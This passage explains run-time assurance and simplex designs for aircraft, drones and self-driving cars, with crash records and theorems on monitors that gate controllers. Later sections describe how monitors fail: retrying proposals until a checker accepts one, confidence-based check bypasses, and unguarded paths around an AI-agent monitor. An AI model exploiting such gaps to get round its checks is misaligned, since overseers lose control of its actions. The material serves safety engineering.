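In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2017), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out, for each kind of advice, the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it will avoid a near collision, meaning a separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They proved these conditions with a theorem prover and compared them with the table's recommendations.

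In a simplified case, another aircraft is flying level at the same altitude, and the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot takes five seconds to respond and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of *g*. The pilot's aircraft gains 39 feet while reaching the required rate of climb, and 25 feet every second after that. It needs about 10.6 seconds in all to gain 100 feet. If the other aircraft will come within 500 feet horizontally sooner than that, the advice to climb is not safe.

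The comparison found cases in which the version of ACAS X under study gave advice that conflicted with the proven conditions. Engineers can examine and correct these specific cases, which they could not identify from a low average collision rate in simulation. The proofs assume that the pilot follows the advice and that the other aircraft keeps flying as it was, so they may not cover an encounter in which the other pilot turns suddenly.

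NASA took the opposite approach with DAIDALUS, software that helps remote pilots keep drones away from other aircraft. Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues (2015), in *DAIDALUS*, started from mathematical definitions and proved that the algorithms for detecting conflicts and finding safe manoeuvres were correct. They then tested the software against the proven algorithms. The tests provide weaker assurance than the proofs because they can miss differences between the software and the algorithms.

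### NASA's drone flights

NASA has also flown drones under run-time assurance. In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues treated a commercial autopilot as the unverified part of an eight-rotor drone. A separate computer watched for hazards and would order the autopilot to hover if the drone was within 50 feet of an obstacle, fly to a chosen landing site if the radio link was lost, or land immediately if less than 200 seconds of battery life remained.

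If several hazards occurred together, the computer chose the most urgent response, ranking immediate landing highest and hovering lowest. Another program, developed with formal methods, checked whether the autopilot could carry out the command. For example, it would not allow hovering if the drone had lost reliable navigation.

In 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the system only recorded what it would have done. In 54 more flights, up to October 2023, it could control the drone. During one of these, it ordered two hovers, a flight to the landing site and an immediate landing, each as the team had intended. Ancel and colleagues report that the autopilot responded almost immediately and as expected in nearly all cases over the whole campaign.

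The drone flew over an empty test range, and the buildings and crowds existed only in software. The team set a high wind speed in the program to make a loss of control seem more likely, and did not damage any motors. A pilot took over after each intervention, and the tests did not evaluate how well the drone flew once it had changed mode. The drone also had no independent backup, since the same commercial autopilot had to carry out the landing or hover. If the autopilot had become unable to control the drone, the monitor could have detected the problem but not corrected it.

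The ranking made the drone's choices predictable, though not obviously the best. During the immediate landing, the drone was in a narrow gap between two virtual buildings, above a dense virtual crowd. The obstacle monitor recommended hovering, but the rule for flight over crowds ranked higher, so the drone began to descend. Anyone who knew the rules could have predicted this, even if they questioned whether the rules should make a drone descend towards a crowd.

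Conflicts become more common as designers add monitors. The F-16's pull-up could take it into the path of another aircraft, so the Air Force has worked on combining Auto GCAS with a system that chooses from nine manoeuvres to avoid mid-air collisions. NASA's work on the F-16 contributed to ASTM's standard for run-time assurance. It also led to a drone design with several monitors, according to Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*. The design includes a component, the "moral compass", that ranks the consequences of breaking each limit. An observer has to know this ranking as well as the individual manoeuvres to predict what the drone will do.

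### Narrow tasks and cautious regulators

Avoiding the ground suits this method unusually well. Mountains do not move, engineers know how an F-16 responds to its controls, and the safe direction is almost always up. The monitor needs the aircraft's state and a map, but does not need information about the mission or the pilot's intentions. AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) reports that AI on the experimental X-62A jet evaded a simulated missile. That jet has a much wider task, and protecting it from the ground would limit only a small part of its behaviour.

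Ground avoidance is harder for small civil aircraft. LeClair and colleagues note that certified autopilots generally pull less than 2 g. At a given speed and dive angle, a 2 g pull-up needs roughly four times as much height as one at 5 g. A small plane diving at 30 degrees and 60 metres per second would need about 49 metres instead of 12, so its backup must act earlier and will cause more false alarms. Offering several escape routes, such as a turn away from a hill, can reduce the problem. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) proposes another approach, a safety filter that avoided the ground in 99.88 per cent of simulated cases without a false alarm, which leaves about one failure in 830.

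Armed forces have been the quickest to accept the method. The US Navy is about to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to a 2026 article in Aviation Week. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will soon add it to its F-16s.

The FAA has certified some automatic functions for civil aircraft, including Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which can take over and land a small aircraft, and systems that keep an aircraft within its normal limits of speed and bank. In FAA-sponsored work, LeClair and colleagues argue that existing rules would also allow Auto GCAS on light aircraft with a single piston engine, but their proposal is not FAA policy. They based it partly on 53 test flights. The system avoided terrain in re-creations of real accidents, but the flights also exposed critical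 deficiencies in its software.

Under the proposal, Auto GCAS would send its commands through the autopilot, which would keep to its normal rates of movement whatever command it received. A single fault could then send the aircraft in the wrong direction but not into a violent manoeuvre, and the pilot would have more time to disconnect the system. LeClair and colleagues also want regulators to accept a small risk that Auto GCAS causes a crash, because an aircraft that needs it will probably crash without it. That argument does not cover false activations, which endanger an aircraft that was safe, so regulators would still need to strictly limit how often these could lead to a crash.

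## What the record of road vehicles shows

Unlike a mountain in the path of an F-16, the people a car has to avoid may brake, turn or step into the road at any moment. Engineers cannot test every traffic situation in advance, so some have the car check each plan just before driving it, by calculating reachable sets for itself and other road users.

### Checking a plan before driving it

*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) tested this method on a modified Cadillac. A planner proposes a path for the next few seconds, and the software adds a manoeuvre that brings the car to a stop in a safe place. For every hundredth of a second, the software calculates the areas of road that the car and each other vehicle might occupy. The plan passes if these areas never overlap and the car cannot leave the road.

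If the new plan fails the check, the car continues with its previous plan, which has already passed and also ends in a stop. It carries out the stop only if the planner repeatedly fails to find a new safe plan. A car that starts with a verified stop therefore always has one available, whichever planner it uses. This follows by the same induction as in a simplex system.

The software cannot allow for everything other drivers could physically do. If it assumed that any oncoming car might swerve across the centre line, it would never approve driving past one on a two-lane road. Althoff and Dolan therefore assume that other drivers obey the traffic rules, except that they may exceed the speed limit by 20 per cent. When a driver breaks a rule, the software stops assuming that this driver will obey it.

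In the tests, the Cadillac pulled out around an obstacle and returned to its lane 27 times at 7.5 m/s, about half of them over potholes and loose tarmac. The obstacle and the other traffic were simulated. The plan passed verification when an oncoming car was at least 110 metres away. With the car 25 metres closer, it failed, and the Cadillac had to keep to its earlier plan and stop behind the obstacle. The two cars could be approaching each other at almost 16 m/s, so 25 metres amounted to about a second and a half. In a third scenario, the oncoming car left its lane partway through the manoeuvre, and the software verified a new plan in which the Cadillac would stop before the other car could reach it.

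Checking this 7.5-second manoeuvre took 4.2 seconds on a laptop. That is fast enough for passing a parked lorry, but if a child steps into the street, the check must finish within about 0.1 seconds. For such emergencies, Althoff and Dolan proposed storing a few manoeuvres verified in advance. Their guarantee also holds only while sensor errors stay within the assumed range. For position and heading, this range covered 99.7 per cent of readings, so about one reading in 370 would fall outside it.

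### Faster checks in Munich traffic

Six years later, Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, reduced the average time for a check to about 36 milliseconds, partly by using a simpler model of the car. Their planner accounts for what other road users will most likely do, which makes the ride comfortable, while the verification software accounts for everything they may legally do. The car follows the planner until the last moment when it is still certain to have a safe escape. If no new plan has passed the check by then, the verification software takes over.

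To show that a BMW's safety did not depend on its planner, the team gave it a deliberately bad one that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. The planner drove the BMW towards a foam car at about 10 m/s without reacting, and the verification software stopped the BMW just before it hit the foam car. In other tests, the BMW swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated car that had cut in and braked, and into the next lane to avoid a foam pedestrian. The BMW stayed safe in all 127 experiments, though the team had staged the dangers.

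Pek and Althoff also recorded four drives by a person in afternoon traffic near Munich, and later calculated when their software would have intervened. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.64 per cent. The team examined each failure and judged 47 to be justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car in front or the sensor data were too uncertain. The other 54 were false alarms. In 33 of these, the software lacked the right-of-way rules and allowed for another car turning across the BMW's path.

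The software ran more than four checks a second, so 54 failed checks out of 6,157 understates how often false alarms interrupted the drive. The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds, so there must have been at least six in about 23 minutes. According to Pek and Althoff, the longest would have slowed the car by only 30 per cent and passengers would not have noticed immediately, which is much milder than an unnecessary 5 g pull-up in a fighter.

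### A rule for following distance

A car can also follow fixed rules about how much room to leave. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents such rules, developed at Mobileye, a company that makes driving technology. The model, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, be careful where you cannot see far, and avoid any accident you can without causing another.

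For the first rule, RSS assumes that the car ahead brakes as hard as it reasonably might, while the car behind needs time to respond and may even be accelerating during that time. Let *v*₁ be the speed of the car behind, *v*₂ the speed of the car ahead, *t* the response time and *a* the greatest acceleration during it. Let *b*₁ be the braking that the car behind can guarantee and *b*₂ the hardest braking it expects from the car ahead. The smallest safe distance is

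*d* = *v*₁*t* + *at*²/2 + (*v*₁ + *at*)²/(2*b*₁) − *v*₂²/(2*b*₂),

or zero if this comes out negative.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The car behind takes half a second to respond, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The car ahead can brake at 8 m/s². During the response time, the car behind travels up to 10.25 metres and reaches up to 21 m/s. It then needs up to 55.1 metres to stop, while the car ahead can stop in 25. The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres, which is a gap of about two seconds.

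If the gap falls below the safe distance, the car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. With several vehicles nearby, the software calculates the acceleration that each one permits and applies the lowest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to prove that the model for motion along the road prevents collisions. The proof also applies to code that the project generated from the model, so an engineer does not have to trust a hand-written translation.

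### When other people break the rules

Choosing *b*₂ involves a compromise, because the braking strength of the car ahead is unknown. Suppose the car ahead actually brakes at 10 m/s² and stops in 20 metres. A car following at exactly 40.4 metres could then hit it at about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h), 5 metres short of where the following car would have stopped. To rule this out for every possible braking strength, the following car would have to stay 65.4 metres back, as if the car ahead were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that normal traffic could not flow with gaps that long, and they want regulators to set the values.

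Better brakes help more than extra caution. If the car behind could guarantee braking at 8 m/s², it would need only 12.8 metres. But it would sometimes have to brake that hard, which could surprise whoever was behind it.

No driving rule can guarantee that a car will never be in a collision. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on all sides, cannot escape if one of them steers into it. RSS guarantees that the car will not cause a collision, and that there will be none if everybody follows the rules. Pek and Althoff object that other road users may not behave as RSS assumes. Their own method has the same limitation, although it adjusts its predictions after it detects a violation. Because both guarantees depend on what other people do, they are more reliable for determining who was at fault than for predicting whether the car will crash.

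### Missed obstacles

The guarantees from both methods, like others of this kind, also hold only if the car detects every relevant obstacle. *Synergistic Simplex* addresses part of this problem for cars that use a neural network to detect obstacles. It adds a second, simpler program that searches data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The program cannot identify what an obstacle is, but engineers can prove that it detects anything above a certain height, which increases with distance. They use this to calculate the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time.

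An earlier version of the design braked for any nearby obstacle, including one in the next lane. The new version also uses the neural network's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator without braking for one in the next lane, and ignores obstacles further to the side.

The team tested both versions in a simulator. To imitate the network missing an obstacle, they recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each version ten times in each situation.

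| | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neural network alone | 10 | 10 |
| Earlier version | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 |

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both safe versions stopped and did not finish the route. In a separate simulator, the simple program passed the obstacle's position to a planner that could change its route. The car then completed the route in 29 of 39 runs.

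Under simplex design, the trusted part of a system normally may not use the output of an unverified part. Here the proof still holds because the network's obstacle detector does not depend on its lane detector, so a fault in obstacle detection alone cannot disable the backup. The simple program may not use anything that the network's obstacle detector relies on, because one error could then affect both.

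The guarantee does not hold if lane and obstacle detection fail together, because the simple program might then place an obstacle in the wrong lane. The same network produces both estimates from the same sensors, so a confusing scene could plausibly cause both errors. The proof also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who walks into the road.

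### Who takes over

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver must take over when prompted. A level 4 car, such as a driverless taxi, handles emergencies itself within its operating domain, meaning the places, weather and speeds it was designed for. A level 5 car could drive anywhere a person can.

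In terms of the simplex architecture, the driver of a level 2 car is both the monitor and the backup. At level 3 the car monitors itself but relies on the driver as the backup. A driver who needs ten seconds to put down a book and understand the traffic will travel 300 metres at 30 m/s before taking over, and nobody can prove that the driver will then do the right thing. At level 4 the backup is a program that engineers can analyse.

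In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had left emergency braking to the safety driver, who was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not correctly predict her path. At roughly 20 m/s, the car was more than 100 metres away when it first detected her, about three times the distance it needed to stop if it braked at 6 m/s².

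### Crash and recall records

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found that Waymo's driverless taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92 per cent fewer with injured pedestrians. The researchers worked for Waymo, but the differences are large and support a statistical prediction that a Waymo taxi is less likely to injure someone than an average driver on similar streets.

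This record of 56.7 million miles is too short for a reliable comparison of deaths. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have roughly one fatal accident per million hours, or per 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. At that rate, they would have about two over this distance. To show that a car was a thousand times safer, a company would need about 30 billion miles. Miles on empty roads are also weaker evidence of safety. So is a low number of interventions by safety drivers, because a company can keep that number down by choosing easy streets.

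A fleet can have a good average record even when all its cars share a fault. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because their software could let them hit gates and chains. In December it recalled about 3,000 because they might drive past a stopped school bus. A company can correct such a fault in every car with one update, which is impossible with human drivers, but until then every car may make the same mistake.

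In January 2026 a Waymo taxi hit a child who had run out from behind a stopped SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The company said the car braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour before the impact and the child had minor injuries. A stricter version of the RSS rule about limited visibility might have prevented the collision, but the car would have to drive very slowly past many parked vehicles with nobody behind them.

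In October 2025 US regulators began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the company's driver-assistance software had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. Comparing these reports with Waymo's record does not show that greater autonomy makes cars safer or more predictable.

Crash rates are hard to compare partly because the cars drive on different roads. Suppose every car has one crash per million miles on motorways and four on city streets, whoever or whatever is driving. A driver-assistance system used on motorways for 90 per cent of its miles, and in the city for the rest, would have 1.3 crashes per million miles. A driverless taxi that stays in the city would have four, so it would look about three times as dangerous even though it drove equally well. Better weather, newer cars or slower streets could bias the comparison in the taxi's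 favour.

Drivers also choose when to switch driver assistance on, and they prevent some of its crashes by taking over. Driverless taxis have no driver to do this, but their companies decide where they operate and can withdraw them from streets where problems arise. The most autonomous cars on the road therefore tend to have the tightest limits on where they go. Their safety record reflects both their autonomy and these limits, so it doesn't reveal the effect of either alone.

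### The Cruise pull-over

On 2 October 2023 a car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi ran over her and stopped, but its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The taxi then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

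The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise. According to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*, Exponent found that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position.

Pulling over is often sensible after a minor bump, because a car that blocks a lane may cause another crash. With a person underneath, the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise's software had already made the suitable response by stopping, but bad information then led it to pull over, which was harmful. A check that the path to the kerb was clear would have helped only if it also covered the space under the car. An engineer who saw "side impact" in the log could have predicted the pull-over, but nobody on the street could have.

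Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the defect could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still. In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, there would be one such collision every three and a half months to three years. A fault this rare could easily go unnoticed in test drives.

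The company's conduct made matters worse. Regulators who judge whether a machine is predictable depend on its maker to tell them what it did. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, according to the state, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash, as Cruise later reported. Koopman (2024) notes that Cruise dismissed many of its leaders and then cut its workforce by 24 per cent.

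### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reports that some of Waymo's taxis switched on their hazard lights and stopped before a junction. Others stopped in the middle, and cars had to swerve around them. Waymo temporarily suspended the service.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributed the gridlock across the city mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of dark signals, but acknowledged that the company's cars had contributed to the congestion. Their software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) explains that a car will occasionally also request a confirmation check before it proceeds.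 The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than usual and formed a backlog, according to a company statement quoted in eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*.

A backlog like this can grow quickly. Suppose a company can answer ten requests a minute and normally receives two. If a power cut raises the number to fifteen, the backlog will grow by five cars a minute and reach 150 after half an hour. A car that sends a request then will wait fifteen minutes. Plans that assume cars need help at different times fail when one event affects them all at once.

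Stopping is also a poor backup in the middle of a junction. It may be the safest response to uncertainty for a single car on a quiet street, but many cars stopping together can block other traffic, possibly including ambulances. Each car may behave as its designers intended while the fleet does something they did not plan for, much as the trading algorithms did in the Flash Crash.

The confirmation checks gave the cars less autonomy than a fixed rule would have and, in the power cut, made them less predictable too. Other drivers could have anticipated a car that took its turn at every dark junction, but they could not tell whether a stationary taxi was waiting for an answer or how long the answer would take. Waymo said it would update the software to handle power cuts better. If the update lets the cars cross more junctions without confirmation, they will have more autonomy and will probably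 be easier for other drivers to predict, as long as they do not misjudge junctions where a person would have told them to wait.

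## When a guarantee survives a change of controller

When a company updates the driving software in thousands of cars, their crash record covers only the old version. The simplex architecture is meant to let engineers replace the primary controller as often as they like without repeating the safety argument, as Pek and Althoff did when they gave their BMW a deliberately bad planner.

*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) extended the guarantee to controllers infected with malware. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets out when the guarantee holds. It calls the monitor a "gate" and the primary controller a "generator", since the controller may generate many proposals before one goes ahead. The classical simplex argument covers one command at a time and assumes the monitor knows the machine's state. The 2026 paper also covers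 controllers that try again after a rejection and monitors with imperfect sensors.

### One test per proposal

Suppose a drone has to land, and its primary controller proposes sites from a list. All the sites are unsafe, but the monitor doesn't know this. It judges each one from a separate noisy measurement and wrongly approves an unsafe site 5 per cent of the time. If the controller proposes a new site after every rejection, the chance that the monitor approves at least one of *k* sites is

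1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is 0.40 for 10 sites and 0.92 for 50. The controller needs no bad intent for this to happen. Many planners retry after a rejection, and systems built on language models often generate several answers and submit the one that a checker prefers.

The calculation assumes that the monitor's errors are independent. If one shared error made it misjudge every site at once, the chance of at least one error would stay at 5 per cent. If no two errors ever coincided, it would be 50 per cent for 10 sites and 100 per cent for 20. Engineers can therefore infer little about the whole system from the error rate for single proposals unless they also know how the errors are related.

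Engineers could limit the controller to 10 proposals and tighten the test until it approves only 0.5 per cent of unsafe sites. The chance of approving at least one unsafe site would then be at most 5 per cent, however the errors were related. But the stricter test would also reject more safe sites. Without a limit on the number of proposals, no error rate above zero is low enough to guarantee the 5 per cent bound.

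Something similar happens when language models solve mathematics problems. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts re-marked answers that an automatic checker had accepted. Of the answers accepted on the second attempt, 28 per cent were wrong. This rose to 35 per cent for answers that took three or four attempts and 49 per cent for those that took five to eight. Harder problems also take more attempts, so retrying probably does not explain the whole increase.

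A monitor's error rate can also change when engineers replace the controller. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) looked at programs written by 17 older language models and checked by a fixed set of tests. The tests passed 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o, a much stronger one. A stronger model's mistakes are presumably harder to spot. Iyengar concludes that engineers must measure the monitor again whenever they change the model, which is work that simplex was supposed to avoid.

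Ray (2026) points out in *What Can Be Enforced?* that blocking an action changes what the controller proposes next. So even with the same controller, an error rate that engineers measured while the monitor was only watching may not hold once the monitor starts to intervene.

### Certifying the whole set

Wan and colleagues address this by having the monitor certify a *permitted set*, which contains every action it would allow at that moment. If the controller proposes an action in the set, the machine carries it out. Otherwise the backup takes over. An action counts as safe if it obeys the rule and leaves the machine in a state from which the backup could still take over. The relevant error rate is then the probability that the permitted set contains any unsafe action.

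For the car 30 metres from a wall at 18 m/s, with brakes that deliver 6 m/s² and ten checks a second, the permitted set contains every acceleration up to about 3.9 m/s². The controller could propose a thousand accelerations, and none in that set would be unsafe. If the monitor's value for the distance is wrong, the set may include unsafe accelerations, but more proposals do not make that error more likely.

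The paper's first theorem is that two probabilities are equal: the probability that the worst possible controller gets an unsafe action carried out, and the probability that the permitted set contains one. The proof has two steps:

1. The machine carries out a proposal only if it is in the permitted set. So if the machine carries out an unsafe proposal, the set must have contained an unsafe action. No controller can do worse than this.
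2. Imagine a controller that knows the machine's true state and the permitted set, and proposes an unsafe action whenever the set contains one. This controller succeeds every time the set is faulty, so no lower limit can cover every controller.

The landing-site monitor fails this standard. It permits every site that passes its test, and with ten unsafe sites, at least one of them passes 40 per cent of the time. The 5 per cent figure was correct, but it was the chance that a given unsafe site passes, and the standard depends on the chance that any of them does.

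The second step assumes an extreme opponent that knows more about the machine's state than the monitor does, which real controllers rarely do. A less strict monitor might be safe enough with a particular controller, but engineers would have to show this again for each new controller. Wan and colleagues stress that certifying the set is necessary only for a guarantee about actions. A machine may take an action that nobody can certify and still come to no harm.

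A monitor can still check proposals one at a time if it never approves an unsafe one, because its error rate stays at zero however often the controller retries. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies this to software agents. The agent must attach a mathematical proof that each action respects an agreed contract, and a small program checks the proof before the action runs. The agent can revise a rejected proof any number of times, but it cannot produce a valid proof for an action that breaks the contract.

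*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares statistical tests with proofs for a system that proposes changes to itself. In one worked case, the system proposes a million changes, and the monitor's false-acceptance rates must add up to no more than 1. The best statistical test could then accept about 87 useful changes, while a monitor that proves changes safe could accept about 500,000 if it could find a proof for half of the safe changes. In a trial on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the proof-based monitor accepted 35 per cent, and its guarantee still depended on an estimated constant.

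### Adding up the risks

Over a whole run, Wan and colleagues limit the probability that the machine breaks its rule to a sum of three risks:

P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σ*ε*ₜ + *η*.

- Γ is the probability that the machine's true state is ever outside the range of states that the monitor considers possible.
- *ε*ₜ is the probability that, at check *t*, the monitor permits an action that would be unsafe in some state within that range.
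- *η* is the probability that the backup, or the advance analysis behind it, fails.

If none of these failures happens, the machine always takes a safe action or switches to the backup while the backup can still cope, so it never breaks the rule. The probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the three failure probabilities. None of these probabilities involves the primary controller, so the limit stays the same if engineers replace that controller, even in the middle of a run.

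If the admission check has an error probability of one in a million and runs ten times a second, the middle term grows to 3.6 per cent after an hour. Wan and colleagues recommend a check with no random element, which permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the monitor's set of possible states. With this check, the middle term is zero. If Γ were 0.1 per cent and *η* 0.05 per cent, the limit for the whole run would be 0.15 per cent.

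Such a check makes the machine more cautious. Suppose the car's sensors may be wrong by 0.5 metres and 0.2 m/s. The monitor must then allow for the car being 29.5 metres from the wall and travelling at 18.2 m/s, so the highest permitted acceleration falls from 3.9 to about 0.25 m/s². Better sensors would recover most of that loss. With this design, imprecise sensors slow the machine down, but they make it dangerous only if engineers underestimate the imprecision.

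If an engineer gives each of a quadrotor's 13 state variables a range that contains the true value 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all 13 ranges are right at once only 51 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent sure of all 13, the engineer must make each range about 50 per cent wider.

The ranges must also hold for the whole run. Althoff and Dolan's range left out about one reading in 370. At that rate, a monitor taking ten independent readings a second would get one outside the range every 37 seconds on average.

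An error range that engineers measured with one controller may be wrong for another. If the old controller flew a drone gently and the new one flies fast enough to blur its camera images, the position errors may grow. The guarantee would then depend on the controller. Wan and colleagues avoid this by requiring the range to hold for every possible controller. Hard physical limits on sensor error meet this requirement, but a range calibrated on ordinary runs with one controller may not.

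### No way round the monitor

The argument depends on the primary controller acting only through the monitor. Suppose a fault lets the controller command the motors directly 1 per cent of the time, and half of its commands at those times are unsafe. The machine will then take an unsafe action at least 0.5 per cent of the time, however good the monitor is. That is more than three times the 0.15 per cent limit in the earlier example.

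A bypass can also be part of the monitor's own rules. Wan and colleagues give the example of a monitor that skips its check when the controller reports high confidence. A new controller that always reports high confidence would in effect have no monitor. The monitor can, however, safely use the controller's suggestions to shrink the permitted set.

In early simplex systems, the monitor, the backup and the primary controller all ran on the same computer. An error in the operating system could therefore disable the protection even if engineers had proved the monitor correct. To prevent this, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues moved the monitor and backup to separate hardware in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (2009). They deliberately introduced faults into the controller and operating system of a machine that balances a pendulum, and the protection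 still worked.

Mohan and colleagues wanted similar protection against attacks such as Stuxnet, a worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers. Stuxnet drove motors that normally ran at 807 to 1,210 hertz up to 1,410 hertz and down to 2, while the operators saw normal readings. In Mohan and colleagues' design, separate hardware can override an infected controller. The hardware also times the controller's program and can detect changes in its running time as small as 0.6 microseconds. The design assumes that only trusted people can reach that hardware.

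Computer security has a similar requirement. CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces a US government security control for a "reference monitor", the part of a system that decides who may access what. The monitor must be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

To show that a monitor is always invoked, engineers have to find every path that could bypass it. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a monitor inside an operating system that checks the actions of AI agents. The paper's first version claimed that all 123 paths from an agent to the system went through the monitor. The author later withdrew this claim after a new count found 59 paths, of which the monitor covered 43. Six of the unguarded paths were direct calls to the operating system.

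### What the sensors cannot settle

Certifying a set of actions is useful only if the set contains something worth doing. Suppose a delivery robot sees an object on its path at dusk that may be a plastic bag or a crouching child. Driving on is safe if it is a bag and unsafe if it is a child. Wan and colleagues' second theorem limits how well any monitor can handle such a pair of situations. It involves three quantities:

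- *α* is the highest acceptable probability that the permitted set contains an unsafe action when the object is a child.
- *β* is the probability that the monitor forbids driving on when the object is a bag.
- *δ* measures how well the monitor's information separates the two situations. It is the largest difference between them in the probability of anything the monitor might observe, from 0 if the two look identical to 1 if the monitor can always tell them apart.

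The theorem is that

*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

Suppose *δ* is 0.2, so that even the best guess between two equally likely situations would be right only 60 per cent of the time. Suppose also that *α* is 0.01, so that the monitor may permit driving on at most 1 per cent of the time when the object is a child. The monitor's decision depends only on its information, so replacing the child with a bag can raise the probability of any decision by at most 0.2. If the object is a bag, the monitor permits driving on at most 21 per cent of the time, and so the robot refuses needlessly at least 79 per cent of the time.

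Better software cannot overcome this limit, which comes from the sensors. The proof covers every rule for turning the same sensor readings into a decision. It also applies to a person who sees only those readings, so giving the decision to a human operator would help only if the operator had other information.

More readings can help. Suppose the two situations shift a sensor's average reading by a tenth of the typical size of its random error, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. A formula in the paper then limits *δ* to 0.05 times the square root of the number of readings. To permit driving to continue 90 per cent of the time with *α* at 0.01, the monitor needs a *δ* of at least 0.89, and so at least 317 readings, which take about half a minute at ten a second. If the two situations produce identical readings, waiting does not help, just as taking more photographs of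 a closed box does not show whether it is empty.

Telling two situations apart is also not always enough to certify an action. Suppose a crane may lift two containers only if their total weight is below a limit, but a scale weighs only the first. The scale can distinguish two containers of 5 tonnes each from two of 20 tonnes each. But if the first weighs 5 tonnes, the crane still cannot certify the lift, because the second could weigh anything.

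Wan, Du and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* and work out how to divide a limited number of measurements. In one example with two unknowns, the best plan for telling two situations apart used every measurement on the more important unknown, but it could never certify the action, however many measurements it took. The best plan for certifying the action used 63 per cent of the measurements on that unknown and the rest on the other. When there are several limits to satisfy, the best plan concentrates on those that leave the machine the least room.

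Designers have three ways to keep a machine safe when its sensors cannot distinguish between two situations. They can exclude one of the situations in advance, for instance by running the robot only on fenced paths that children cannot enter. They can have the machine act only in ways that are safe in both situations, such as steering well clear of the object at walking pace. They can also have the backup stop the robot if the path is too narrow for that. These options restrict where the robot can go, slow it down or halt its progress, but each keeps its behaviour within the bound.

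Designers can also choose to accept more risk. Raising *α* from 0.01 to 0.1 would lift the limit on driving on, from 21 per cent to 30 per cent. That might be reasonable if the worst outcome were scratched paint, but not if a child could be injured.

### What the theorems leave open

Wan and colleagues take the safe actions and the backup's reliability as given. Engineers still have to calculate the safe set, and if their model leaves something out, as the model of Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot did, *η* will be larger than they think. A new controller may also need new hardware. If a heavier computer lengthens the car's stopping distance, engineers must redo the calculation even though the monitor's rule has not changed.

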